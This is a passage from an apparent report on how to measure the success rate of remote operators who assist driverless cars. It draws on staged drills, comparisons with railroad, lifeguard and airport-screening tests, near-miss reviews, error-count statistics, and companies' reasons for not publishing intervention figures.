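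A replayed recording of a real scene looks authentic, but it can't respond to the operator's actions. Replays therefore suit questions that the operator can answer in one word. A drill that asks the operator to draw a path needs a simulated scene, because the operator expects to see the car follow that path. A replay also has to match the current time and weather, since an operator who saw a sunny street at 2 am would know it was a drill.

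Some drills should present harmless scenes, such as a parked bus with its lights off. Otherwise an operator who answers "wait" to everything would get full marks. Drills should also happen at random hours, and the record should include how busy the operator was.

Step 4 needs more than one safeguard, because a reply that reached a real car could cause an accident. Operators can also act outside the software. One who sees a staged crash may phone for an ambulance, so a supervisor has to be ready to stop the call.

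A drill also occupies an operator whom a real car may need. With 70 operators on duty, a one-minute drill takes up about 1.4% of the centre's capacity for that minute, which hardly matters when demand is low. It matters more if the drill occupies one of only two people on the shift trained to use a particular tool. The company could start a drill only when enough suitably trained operators are free, and cancel it as soon as real requests begin to queue.

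That rule would confine the drills to quiet periods, when operators probably do best. To test busy periods safely, the company could bring in extra staff to answer the real requests while a colleague gets several staged ones at once. It should keep withdrawn drills in the data, marked as unfinished, because they will mostly come from busy periods. A drill for a citywide power cut would occupy everybody, so the company should run it on a separate copy of the queue, staffed by an additional shift that does not know what is coming.

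### Train crews and lifeguards

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Program of operational tests and inspections; recordkeeping* requires US railroads to test their staff regularly on the operating rules. A related rule in the eCFR, the code's online edition, requires at least one unannounced test of every locomotive engineer per calendar year. A tester might set a signal to something less than "clear" and watch what the engineer does. The railroad has to spread the tests over its operating hours and record the results. Federal inspectors who came to watch such tests warned the railroad a week or two ahead, but the Federal Railroad Administration's *1993 Operational Tests* (1993) told them to make sure the employees did not know.

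These rules did not guarantee useful tests. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Operating Rules* (2008) reported weaknesses in how nearly all railroads ran their programmes. Some railroads treated testing as "a numbers-generating exercise" and carried out few meaningful tests. Federal inspectors found many violations on lines where the railroads found few. The agency wanted more tests of the rules whose violation causes accidents, such as those for track switches. In January 2005, a crew at Graniteville, South Carolina, left a switch in the wrong position, which diverted a freight train into a parked one. Nine people died from the chlorine gas that escaped.

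The inspectors may have looked where they expected trouble, so the gap between their findings and the railroads' does not measure how far off the railroads' figures were. But a remote operations centre that chose its own drills could easily make the same mistake as the railroads and collect thousands of passes on easy scenes.

Tests of lifeguards had worse results. In the summer of 2001 the aquatic safety company Ellis and Associates ran about 500 tests at more than 90 US pools whose staff did not know about the study beforehand. A tester sank a manikin and started a clock. The lifeguards noticed it within 10 seconds, the industry's standard, in 9% of the tests and within 30 seconds in 43%. They took 74 seconds on average, and in 14% of the tests they had not noticed it after three minutes.

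Poseidon Technologies, which sold computer systems for detecting drowning swimmers, commissioned the study. Water Safety Guy's blog post *Lifeguard Red-Shirt Drills Can Give False Results* complains that such companies revived these drills to prove that something was wrong with lifeguarding. This commercial interest is a reason for caution, but it would not by itself make a lifeguard miss a manikin for three minutes.

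Glare and distance may have caused some of the failures in 2001, however alert the lifeguards were. From 2003, Canada's Lifesaving Society ran exercises in which experienced lifeguards knew about the manikin and were looking for it. Even in calm water they often could not see it from 10 metres away, and with waves they sometimes had to come within 2 metres.

A remote operations centre can separate these causes by showing a failed drill to a second operator who knows it is a test. If that person can't see the bus's lights either, the company should check the camera or the screen. The cause doesn't affect the credited rate, because a child at the bus stop would be in danger either way.

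### Inserted images and smuggled weapons

Airports have better evidence on whether drills predict performance. Many use threat image projection, in which software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they spot a threat, and the system immediately reveals whether it was a test. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which someone tried to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint in a bag.

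Screeners who scored well on the inserted images also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 1.5 times the odds of success. But screeners found a smaller share of the items in the covert tests (79%) than of the inserted images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who detects 90% of inserted images should not be expected to detect 90% of real threats.

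A statistical model of covert tests implies that an average screener at one checkpoint would find about 82% of guns in the easiest tests and about 35% in the hardest. A remote operations centre could likewise produce almost any success rate by changing the mix of easy and hard scenes, so it has to choose the mix before the drills begin and justify the choice.

Real attacks are too rare to show whether covert test results match performance in real attacks. The airport data therefore support using drills to compare two groups of operators or two screen designs, but they give much less support for using a drill score as the credited rate.

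### Volunteers at simulated workstations

Most research on remote vehicle operators uses volunteers who know they are taking part in a study. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, tested 34 people with the technical qualifications that German law requires of remote operators. The volunteers had to confirm that a puddle was harmless, set a path round a parked vehicle, and choose a new route at a road closure. They took an average of 6 to 8 seconds to accept a request and another 29 to 54 seconds to resolve it.

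In some trials, participants also did a memory task aloud. The task did not slow their acceptance of requests, but they took about 7 seconds longer to resolve requests with the harder version than with the easier one. Schrank and colleagues timed the responses but did not score whether they were correct, so their results cannot provide a success rate.

Setting a path took participants nearly a minute in total. Many responses at that pace would have come too late at the flooded junction described earlier, where about 60 seconds were available. Professionals should be faster than these participants, who had spent 5 to 10 minutes exploring the screens before a guided run through the tasks.

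In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 volunteers with no experience of remote control to guide up to four cars at once through roadworks within 120 seconds. With more cars, the volunteers left more requests unresolved and kept each car waiting longer. They did best when the software offered a few paths to choose from. Drawing a path with the mouse worked least well, and its disadvantage grew sharply with four cars. A success rate measured with one screen design and one request at a time therefore may not hold for another design or a busier shift.

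Other studies are less like the operator's job. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) had 36 people click through photographs of about 50 metres of an American street to find out which of two screen layouts they preferred. This is a sensible way to design a screen, but the study wasn't meant to measure how often operators succeed.

These conditions are very different from those of a night shift. In Schrank and colleagues' trials with the memory task, a request appeared after 25 seconds of automated driving, and the volunteers had already rehearsed each scene. When the school bus appears at 4 am, an operator may have answered a hundred harmless questions since midnight.

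Laboratory results can understate real performance as well as overstate it. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 papers on people taking over from automation inside the car. Drivers took about 1.1 seconds on average in 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, compared with 2.7 seconds across the research literature. The manufacturers' drivers were probably professionals watching the road, so the people differed as well as the setting. Liang and colleagues also point out that some drivers take much longer than average, and those slow responses matter most for a credit of 0.99.

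A developer can't confidently correct a laboratory result for all these differences, so it has to test its own operators on their ordinary shifts.

### From a drill to a real demand

Even on an ordinary shift, a drill may not look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 inserted images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inserted into a bag. The screeners knew that every image contained an inserted threat, so these figures overstate how many tests they would have recognised at work. The figures also suggest that the method of insertion matters. A developer that pastes a computer-generated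 bus into live video risks similar flaws, which replaying a complete recording avoids.

Operators may learn to recognise even good drills, for example because the car's name is missing from the fleet map or a colleague mentions a bus that turned up at lunchtime. According to *Covert Testing*, a page by the US airport security agency, testers switch to harder tests once officers consistently discover the old ones. This keeps the officers alert, but success rates from before and after the change are not comparable.

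A company can check whether its drills are convincing by asking operators, after a sample of real and staged requests, to guess which were drills. The drills are convincing if operators guess no better than chance. If operators are often right, the company should report scores separately for the drills they did not suspect. The question might make operators suspicious, so it is better to ask at the end of a shift.

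Mistaking a real emergency for a drill would be more dangerous. Buser and colleagues raise a related concern that screeners who see threats only as inserted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it inserted nothing. A remote operations centre should therefore never let operators ask whether a request is real, and should score them only on their response.

Frequent drills may also make operators more alert. People tend to miss things they rarely see. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary trials, a T appeared 10% of the time. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T and gave feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials.

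The extra alertness from drills protects the public while the drills continue, so a safety case that uses the scores would have to commit the company to continuing them. The benefit may also be narrow. In a second experiment, students searched for both T and O, and the improvement for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the extra trials. Similarly, operators who see a staged school bus every week may get no better at noticing floodwater.

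The effect may be small if drills occur at a realistic frequency. The airport inserted threats into 2.9% of bags. An operator who answers 30 requests an hour for 35 hours a week handles about 4,500 a month, so one drill a month would hardly make dangerous requests seem common. The operator would need about 130 drills a month to match the airport's rate.

The most serious limitation is that a staged request starts after the machine has asked for help. It tests only part of the four-step chain:

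| Step | What a staged request tests |
|---|---|
| The machine recognises that it needs help | Nothing |
| An operator connects | Queue and staffing, but not the mobile link |
| The operator judges correctly and in time | Correctness and speed |
| The machine carries out the input | Nothing, because the company blocks the reply |

The centre's drills don't test whether a car asks for help, so its scores would stay perfect even if three cars drove into a closed stretch of freeway without asking. The developer needs other tests for the steps the drills miss. It could park a hired school bus on a closed street with its lights flashing and send a real car towards it without telling the operators. This would test every step, including whether the car asks for help. But each test needs a crew and a street, and 29 tests without a failure would support a success rate of only 0.90.

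### A year of drills at one centre

Suppose a centre keeps 70 operators on duty day and night. That takes 11,760 operator-hours a week, so if each person works 35 hours, the centre needs 336 operators. If each gets one dangerous drill and one harmless drill a month, the centre runs 8,064 drills a year, or about 22 a day. At a minute each, they take 134 hours a year, about 0.02% of the operators' time.

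Only the 4,032 dangerous drills count towards the credit. Each operator takes 12 of them, so with the within-operator correlation of 0.05 used earlier, they are equivalent to about 2,600 independent drills. The table's figures are for a company that spreads these drills evenly over eight hazards and all hours, and rotates operators through the shifts.

| Dangerous drills counted | Number in a year | Rate supported if none fail | Failures allowed for a claim of 0.99 |
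|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,032 | 0.998 | 26 |
| Midnight to 6 am | 1,008 | 0.996 | 4 |
| One hazard | 504 | 0.993 | 1 |
| One hazard, midnight to 6 am | 126 | 0.976 | Too few drills |

This is far more than ordinary operation can provide for a rare hazard. Drills also provide evidence faster after a change to the system. If the company releases new software every six weeks, it can run about 465 dangerous drills per version, enough to support a claim of 0.99 if none fail. The large fleet in the earlier example would meet only 120 real demands in that time.

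The figures for a single hazard depend on how many different scenes the drills use. If all 504 school bus drills come from ten recordings, and drills from the same recording have a correlation of 0.05, they are equivalent to about 145 independent drills and support a figure of 0.979. If the 504 drills come from 100 recordings instead, they support 0.992. The company therefore gains more from finding new scenes than from repeating old ones.

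Twelve drills a year are too few to judge any one operator. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 inserted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. Twelve drills would give an estimated reliability of about 0.2 if operators differ as much as those screeners did. The company shouldn't discipline anyone based on so few drills, which would also give operators a strong reason to warn each other about them.

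Suppose the operators fail 20 of the 4,032 dangerous drills. That result supports a success rate of 0.99 in drills, but a safety case needs the rate in real emergencies. At the European airport, screeners' scores on inserted images passed 90% in the later years, but they missed 21% of the items in covert tests. If they missed about 10% of the inserted images, they missed the covert-test items roughly twice as often. If the operators' failure rate also doubled outside drills, the supported success rate would fall from 0.99 to 0.98. Doubling is a guess for any job other than airport screening, and running more drills would not improve the guess.

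Suppose drills show a 99% success rate, and other tests show that recognition, the mobile link and the car's execution each work 99% of the time. The whole chain then works about 96% of the time, which leaves about four times as many demands unresolved as the drill result alone would suggest.

A company with a large fleet could measure the factor instead of guessing it. Its fleet has about 1,040 real demands a year, and at the failure rate seen in the drills, its operators would fail about five of those they answer. If reviewers found ten or more failures on comparable scenes, chance would be unlikely to explain them, and the company should lower its credit. A company with 100 cars has about 36 demands a year and would probably see no failures even if its operators did worse than in the drills, so it would have to keep using the guess.

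## Whether near-miss reviews and error trends reveal risk

A small fleet may have only one or two failed takeovers a year, which is too few to estimate a success rate. The company can still learn a lot from each failure, and from near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. A good review explains why the operator failed and, for a near miss, what prevented harm. The company can also count operator errors each month and watch for a rise.

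### Reviewing one wrong answer

Suppose a robotaxi stops at dusk behind a parked fire engine and sends a remote operator the question "Is the lane ahead clear?" The operator answers "Yes" after four seconds. The car moves off, brakes for a firefighter who steps into the lane, and stops two metres short of a fire hose lying across the road. Driving over the hose could have cut off the water to a crew inside a building.

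This event counts as one failure in a success rate, but a reviewer would use the recording to find out which defences held. The car recognised that it needed help, but the operator gave the wrong answer, and the car's own check did not catch the mistake because the sensors missed a flat hose on wet tarmac. The car stopped only because a firefighter happened to be in the way, so the reviewer should treat the event as serious even though the car stopped with room to spare.

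The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, judged the seriousness of near misses mainly by the distance between aircraft. Its review panels examined cases in which aircraft had kept less than 66% of the required separation, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013). Air traffic officials objected that this threshold could exclude cases in which only a cockpit alarm prevented a collision.

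The reviewer then looks for the cause. "Operator error" is too vague to be useful. Half of the FAA's error reports gave the cause as "inappropriate use of displayed data", which did not always reveal whether the controller was tired, badly trained or inexperienced. In the fire hose case, the cause could lie in the person, the screen, the question or the workload. The company could test these by showing the scene to other operators and changing one thing at a time, with a new group of ten for each version. The results might look like this:

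| What the company changes | Wrong answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| Fewer requests waiting | 5 |
| Sharper image | 2 |
| Question asks about hoses and cables | 1 |

Six of the ten operators in the first group made the same mistake, so retraining the original operator would achieve little. The wording of the question probably matters, since an operator may take "clear" to mean clear of vehicles. But the groups are small, and a gap as large as six mistakes to one would arise by chance about 6% of the time even if the wording made no difference. The company should test the new question on more people before relying on it.

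The review should also cover what happened after the mistake. The FAA's panels found that controllers recovered poorly in 41% of the events analysed, and that more than half of the recovery efforts brought the aircraft closer together. Recovery was poor in 76 of the 87 most severe events. In the fire hose case, the reviewer would check whether the operator noticed the hose after answering, and whether the software let the operator withdraw the "Yes".

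A company also has to compare its reviews with each other. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The FAA's systems had recorded thousands of earlier close encounters between helicopters and airliners. But the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that the FAA largely reviewed them one at a time, to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and so missed the pattern.

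### Errors missing from the count

The number of errors in a company's records depends on three things:

reported errors = opportunities for error × error rate × share of errors reported

Only the error rate measures how well people perform. The total number of reported errors is hard to interpret because the share of errors that people report can change a great deal while their performance stays the same.

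In US air traffic control, reported controller errors rose by 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal 2010. The FAA said the rise was mostly due to better reporting. It had a programme that let controllers report their own mistakes without punishment, and software that detected when aircraft near airports flew too close together.

The DOT Office of Inspector General found that this explained only part of the rise. The centres that handle high-altitude traffic had used automatic detection for years, and their error count also rose, from 353 to 489. Another 147 of the new errors were landings in Southern California that a waiver had allowed. The FAA's safety oversight service revoked the waiver and reclassified the landings as errors.

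| Source of the increase | Additional errors |
|---|---|
| High-altitude centres | 136 |
| Reclassified landings | 147 |
| Everything else | 370 |
| Total | 653 |

The rise at the high-altitude centres suggests that controllers really were making more errors. For the remaining 370, these figures cannot distinguish worse performance from better detection.

A flat count can mislead too. The total for fiscal 2011 was 1,895, almost the same as the year before, but the FAA had reclassified 157 runway events at Charlotte as non-events. With those included, the total would have risen about 9%. At Dallas/Fort Worth, managers deliberately mislabelled controllers' errors to keep the numbers down, and the FAA failed to detect it. An earlier report by the DOT Office of Inspector General counted 39 errors that managers had blamed on pilots and 23 that they had called "non-events".

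The Washington collision shows how much the count of close encounters depends on how they are detected. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave several measures of close encounters near the airport, covering different but overlapping periods, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

| Measure | Average per month |
|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters | 1.5 |
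| Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an airliner | 5.6 |
| Cockpit alarms instructing pilots to avoid another aircraft | 15 |
| Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

The gap between 1.5 and 390 reflects differences in what these measures count as well as under-reporting. Even so, anyone who relied on pilots' reports would have had little idea how often aircraft came close together.

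People still had to judge what the software found, so automatic detection did not solve the problem. Between June 2022 and May 2025, the software flagged 874 events around the airport, and the FAA's reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. An FAA manager acknowledged that reviewers could disagree about how likely a collision was. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends that the FAA create an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such events.

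Inspectors from the HHS Office of Inspector General measured under-reporting in hospitals directly, by independently identifying harm to patients and then checking whether the hospitals had recorded it. Their 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14% of harmful events among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people.

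The HHS Office of Inspector General's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found the situation better but still poor. The inspectors traced 299 harmful events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018, and hospitals provided information on 266 of those events. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm and explained them as known complications or side effects. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease.

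The later study also counted events that hospitals had captured through other surveillance systems, so some of the improvement may come from this broader measure. If a hospital's capture rate rose from 14% to 51%, its recorded events would more than triple even if harm to patients stayed the same. A manager who saw only the total might conclude that the hospital had become much more dangerous.

Even recorded events may not reach outside authorities. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported only 5 of the 15 captured events that they were required to report externally.

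Hospital administrators knew that their incident counts were incomplete. They told the HHS Office of Inspector General for the 2012 study that they kept using the reporting systems mainly because they valued staff members' accounts of what had happened. This is sensible, because a nurse's account can reveal the cause of a mistake even if most similar mistakes go unreported.

### How companies treat mistakes

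A remote operations centre has an advantage over a hospital ward because its software can log every exchange. The letters to Senator Markey describe different ways of using those logs.

| Company | How it looks for errors | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Quality checks on a sample of events | Instant decertification and retraining |
| Tesla | Random audits of help requests, weekly audits of selected sessions | Removal from duty for coaching |
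| May Mobility | Regular review of an interactions database, live observation by managers | A simulation of the event and one-to-one counselling, then dismissal for severe or persistent problems |
| Aurora | Review of recorded sessions | An investigation that may change the tools or procedures |
| Zoox | Regular tests and audits, live supervision | Immediate feedback and support |

Aurora's approach is closest to the fire hose review. Interiano writes that the company uses established methods for investigating human error and may change its tools based on what it finds. Aurora also prohibits retaliation against employees who report safety concerns. May Mobility's simulations could help other operators learn from a mistake, though the company shouldn't then use the same scene to test those operators.

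Waymo's rule stops an agent who misunderstands a road sign from answering more questions until retrained, but it could also discourage agents from reporting their own mistakes. An agent who realises a minute after answering that the answer was wrong could lose their certification by reporting it, and might face no consequences for staying silent. McNamara does not say whether Waymo treats mistakes more leniently when agents report them. Tesla's removals and May Mobility's dismissals could have the same effect.

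The Washington investigation found some evidence that fear of punishment discourages reporting. One air traffic safety specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final, and she described being harassed for objecting to unsafe practices. But removing the threat of punishment may not be enough. According to Homendy, army helicopter crews said they felt comfortable raising concerns, yet pilots in the brigade involved filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Homendy cites research in which pilots said they also failed to report because filing took effort and they doubted it would change anything.

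Logs reduce this problem, because a company can find a wrong answer without the operator's cooperation, but they do not remove it. If operators give 100,000 answers a month, 100 of them dangerously wrong, and reviewers check a random 1%, the reviewers would see about one of the 100. Operators may not know that the other 99 were wrong either. McNamara writes that an exchange usually lasts only seconds before the operator returns to a general pool, so the operator may never see what the car did next.

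Some problems leave nothing in the log. An operator may misread the screen and correct the mistake just before answering, or struggle to concentrate at the end of a shift. The company will learn of these only if the operator mentions them.

The seven letters include no counts of operator errors or self-reports, so they cannot show whether sanctions make remote operators less willing to report. Motional's statement that remote help has caused no near misses is also hard to interpret without knowing what the company counts as a near miss and how it looks for them. Outsiders sometimes supply the missing information, as when Austin's school district reported the January school bus incident that the NTSB investigated.

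### Comparing one period with another

To compare error counts over time, a company needs to define errors and choose sessions the same way throughout. If it has to change the definition, it can score a batch of old sessions under both versions to see how much the counts differ.

The company also has to report how many sessions it reviewed. The Washington figures in Michigan Public (2025) include a comparable total, with 15,214 close encounters between airliners and helicopters over 944,179 commercial flight operations, or about one for every 62 operations. In 85 cases, or about one in 11,000 operations, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

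Reviewers need to agree on what counts as an error, and simple percentages can exaggerate how well they agree. Suppose two reviewers score the same 1,000 sessions. Each marks ten as containing errors, but only five of those sessions are the same. They agree on 99% of sessions because nearly all are fine. Of the 15 sessions that either reviewer marked, they agree on only a third. Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance, would be 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. At that level, replacing one reviewer could change which operators appear to make mistakes.

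Changes in difficulty can hide an improvement. In this invented example, operators get better at both easy and hard requests, but the software learns to handle many of the easy ones itself:

| | Share of requests that are hard | Error rate on easy requests | Error rate on hard requests | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.95% |
| Year 2 | 40% | 0.4% | 4% | 1.84% |

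The overall error rate nearly doubles, although operators make a fifth fewer errors on each kind of request. The company can correct for the change in the mix of requests by applying the second year's error rates to the first year's mix, which gives 0.76%. Motional would need a similar correction to compare its current operators with those of 2022, because the problems they deal with have changed so much.

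### Separating a real change from chance

Even a fair comparison can mislead if the numbers are small. Suppose reviewers check the same number of comparable sessions in two quarters and find 12 errors in the first and 6 in the second. If the true error rate stayed the same, each of the 18 errors was equally likely to fall in either quarter, like the result of a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6, in either direction:

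p = 2 × P(6 or fewer heads in 18 tosses) = 2 × 31,180 / 262,144 ≈ 0.24

Chance alone would produce such a split about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the true error rate runs from an 85% fall to a 44% rise. A halving would be statistically significant at the customary 0.05 level only if the count started at 28 or more.

A company that collects figures every month can use a control chart, which shows how much variation to expect if nothing has changed. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random sessions a month and find these numbers of errors:

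| Months | Errors found each month |
|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 7, 12, 9, 6, 10, 8, 11, 9, 13, 5, 8, 10 |
| 13 to 20 | 12, 14, 11, 13, 15, 10, 16, 12 |

The average for the first year is 9. For counts of rare, independent errors, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average, here 3. Control charts usually set their limits three standard deviations either side of the average:

limits = 9 ± 3 × √9 = 0 and 18

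Errors fell from 13 to 5 in month 10, but both numbers are well within the limits, so a manager who praised the team for the drop would be rewarding luck.

Starting in month 13, all eight months are above 9, though none exceeds 18. If the true average were still 9, eight such months in a row would occur only about once in 1,200 tries. Under many control chart rules, a run like this counts as a signal. The company should look for something that changed around month 13, such as a new screen or more cars per operator.

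The monthly count varies more when errors cluster by operator. If the 1,000 sessions came from 50 operators with 20 sessions each, the earlier multiplier of 1.95 would raise the upper limit from 18 to about 22. The run would also be weaker evidence if the same few operators caused most of the errors each month.

A chart of all requests can easily hide worse performance in the cases that matter most. If one request in 100 is a demand, the monthly sample of 1,000 requests contains only about ten demands. If the operators' failure rate on demands rose from 1% to 5%, the chart would show an average of 0.4 more errors a month.

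A separate chart for dangerous drills would be more useful. The centre in the earlier example runs 336 of these drills a month, and its operators fail about 1.7 of them. The chart's upper limit would be about 5.5, so six failures in a month would be a warning. If the failure rate doubled, the first warning would take about eight months on average. That is slow, but a chart of ordinary demands would be even slower, because the large fleet has only about 87 a month. The developer could commit in its safety case to reduce the operators' credit after a warning, until new tests show that they have recovered.

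Near-miss reviews and error charts can't set the initial credit for remote human intervention. The reviews start from events that somebody noticed, so they leave out most of the successes and many of the missed demands for intervention. A steady error chart doesn't show that performance is good, since operators who fail one demand in ten every month also produce a steady chart.

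## Why developers rarely publish intervention figures

Most of the calculations so far need counts that only the companies have. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies for some of these counts, and their replies are the fullest public explanation of why they keep such figures private.

### What the senator asked

On 3 February Markey (2026) put 14 questions about remote operations to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. One was how often remote assistance sessions occur, for example per mile or per trip, and what share of them lead to human input that changes the vehicle's driving plan. No company gave either number. The table summarises the companies' replies.

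| Company | Answer on frequency | Reason for giving no figure |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It "varies" | Operational details are proprietary |
| May Mobility | It changes continually | Confidential, and could mislead |
| Motional | Share of one type of problem, no totals | None |
| Nuro | None | Security, privacy and proprietary information |
| Tesla | None | Trade secrets |
| Waymo | Requests per mile have fallen | Trade secrets, and the raw count is "not material" |
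| Zoox | None | None |

Some of the companies objected mainly to publication. Aurora offered a briefing that would protect its information, and Tesla offered to discuss other channels. Waymo said the data did not belong in a letter that others might publish without legal protection.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treated all seven replies as refusals and argued that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate. He wrote that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, but the companies' silence raises questions about how autonomous their vehicles are.

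This dispute is about how often humans help. A credited intervention rate depends on how often that help succeeds, which none of the 14 questions covered. The closest one was about input that alters the driving plan, but it would also have counted input that made the plan worse, such as the "No" in Austin.

Markey also asked how the companies measure their operators' performance. Several described audits or scores for correctness, but he did not ask for the results and none of them volunteered any. The inquiry therefore does not show whether the companies would refuse to publish a success rate.

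### The reasons they gave

McNamara writes that figures on the frequency of requests would give competitors "deep insights" into Waymo's engineering progress and growth plans. This is plausible, since request rates by city and hour would show a rival where Waymo's software performs poorly and how many staff the company needs. A single national figure published after a six-month delay would reveal much less.

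Waymo has already revealed part of what it calls confidential. McNamara's letter lists operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, but it also gives figures of about 70 agents on duty and more than 3,000 cars. That is at least 43 cars per agent, although the ratio in service is lower because the whole fleet is never on the road at once.

Nuro's main concern is security. In the company's reply, Owens (2026) writes that publishing details of its technology, operations and data management "could create security vulnerabilities". That is a good reason to withhold how operators log in, but a monthly count of requests would hardly help anyone break into the link.

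Peak capacity is more sensitive, because someone who knew that a remote centre could handle only 20 requests a minute would have a good idea how many cars to obstruct to overwhelm it. According to the California State Assembly, activists immobilised driverless cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

May Mobility makes the best argument against publishing raw counts. DuPuis writes that companies do not define these measures in a standard way, so the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". A company whose cars send requests only when stuck would report far fewer than Waymo, whose cars also send them when they could proceed. A ranking by number of requests would make that company look more advanced even if its cars drove worse.

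DuPuis adds that the technology changes so fast that past results do not indicate future performance. If that were strictly true, May Mobility could not use its own records in a safety case either. Rapid change is a good reason to publish the dates and software version alongside a figure.

Even one company's own trend can mislead. In the invented month described earlier, a fleet sent 10,000 requests and met 150 demands, 40 of them without sending a request. Suppose a new software release halves the number of requests. There are at least two ways this could happen:

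| | Before | Cars drive better | Cars ask less readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Demands | 150 | 75 | 150 |
| Demands with no request | 40 | 20 | 75 |

In the last column, the cars need help as often as before but miss nearly twice as many demands. Anyone who saw only the request count would think the company had improved in both cases. Given Waymo's crash record, better driving is the likelier explanation for its falling request rate, but that record would not show missed demands that ended without a crash.

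### California's disengagement reports

California's experience supports May Mobility's objection. For years the state required companies to report how often their test vehicles disengaged from autonomous mode. The California State Assembly explains that a disengagement occurred when autonomous mode was deactivated because the technology had failed or safety required it. In most cases a safety driver took the wheel.

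The California DMV's last annual release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), covered the year to 30 November 2025. Nearly half of the test miles were driverless. The reports left out driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for a commercial service, so they did not include Waymo's paid trips.

Disengagement reports also left out most remote assistance. When a remote operator suggests a path, the on-board system stays in charge, so the event doesn't count as a disengagement. A driverless test car could have received advice 50 times a day and still had no disengagements to report.

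Counts of "disengagements" can differ widely. Markey cites a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to "disengage" the driving system about 30 times a day. That daily figure is higher than the total of 21 disengagements Waymo had reported for all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles.

Markey says the reason for the gap is unclear. The most likely explanation is that the operator and the company were counting different things. An operator who steps in to get a car around a delivery van might well call that a disengagement, but the state's definition covered only disengagements due to failures or for safety. The operator was anonymous, and nobody has published the logs that would settle the matter.

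The figures were also hard to compare between companies. Suppose one company reports a disengagement every 100,000 miles and another every 10,000. The first may have better software, or it may test on quiet suburban roads. It may also tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which improves the figure but makes the tests more dangerous.

California dropped the reports in its April 2026 rules. The California DMV said it was modernising data reporting and focusing on "new safety metrics", including system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. It did not explain what was wrong with the old measure, but the DMV's new rules may point to a problem. When a test driver takes over because of a system failure, the company must now report it "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict what would have happened. Without that clause, a company could replay a takeover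 in a simulator and leave it out if the simulated car avoided a crash.

The new definition may exclude some takeovers that the old one covered. It defines a system failure as a malfunction that stops the vehicle from driving reliably. If a test driver brakes because the car has confidently misidentified a school bus, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The old definition would have included that takeover because safety required it.

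### Motives the companies do not state

Critics suspect that the companies have other reasons for silence. These are inferences, since no company has admitted to them.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey believes the companies are hiding how much their vehicles depend on people. Its staff are especially suspicious of Tesla, whose "Full Self-Driving" system for private cars needs constant human supervision despite its name. A high request rate would embarrass a company that advertises full autonomy, even if most requests were about minor problems such as litter.

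A high request rate might also worry investors. The main financial attraction of the service is that it needs no drivers, and a high rate could suggest that the cost of remote operators will grow with the fleet. A falling rate like Waymo's would reassure investors, but the company gives no numbers.

Fear of lawsuits is another possible motive. If a company had published an error rate of 2%, a person injured after bad advice could argue that the company knew about the danger and carried on. The letters do not mention this risk, though a company's lawyers would surely think of it.

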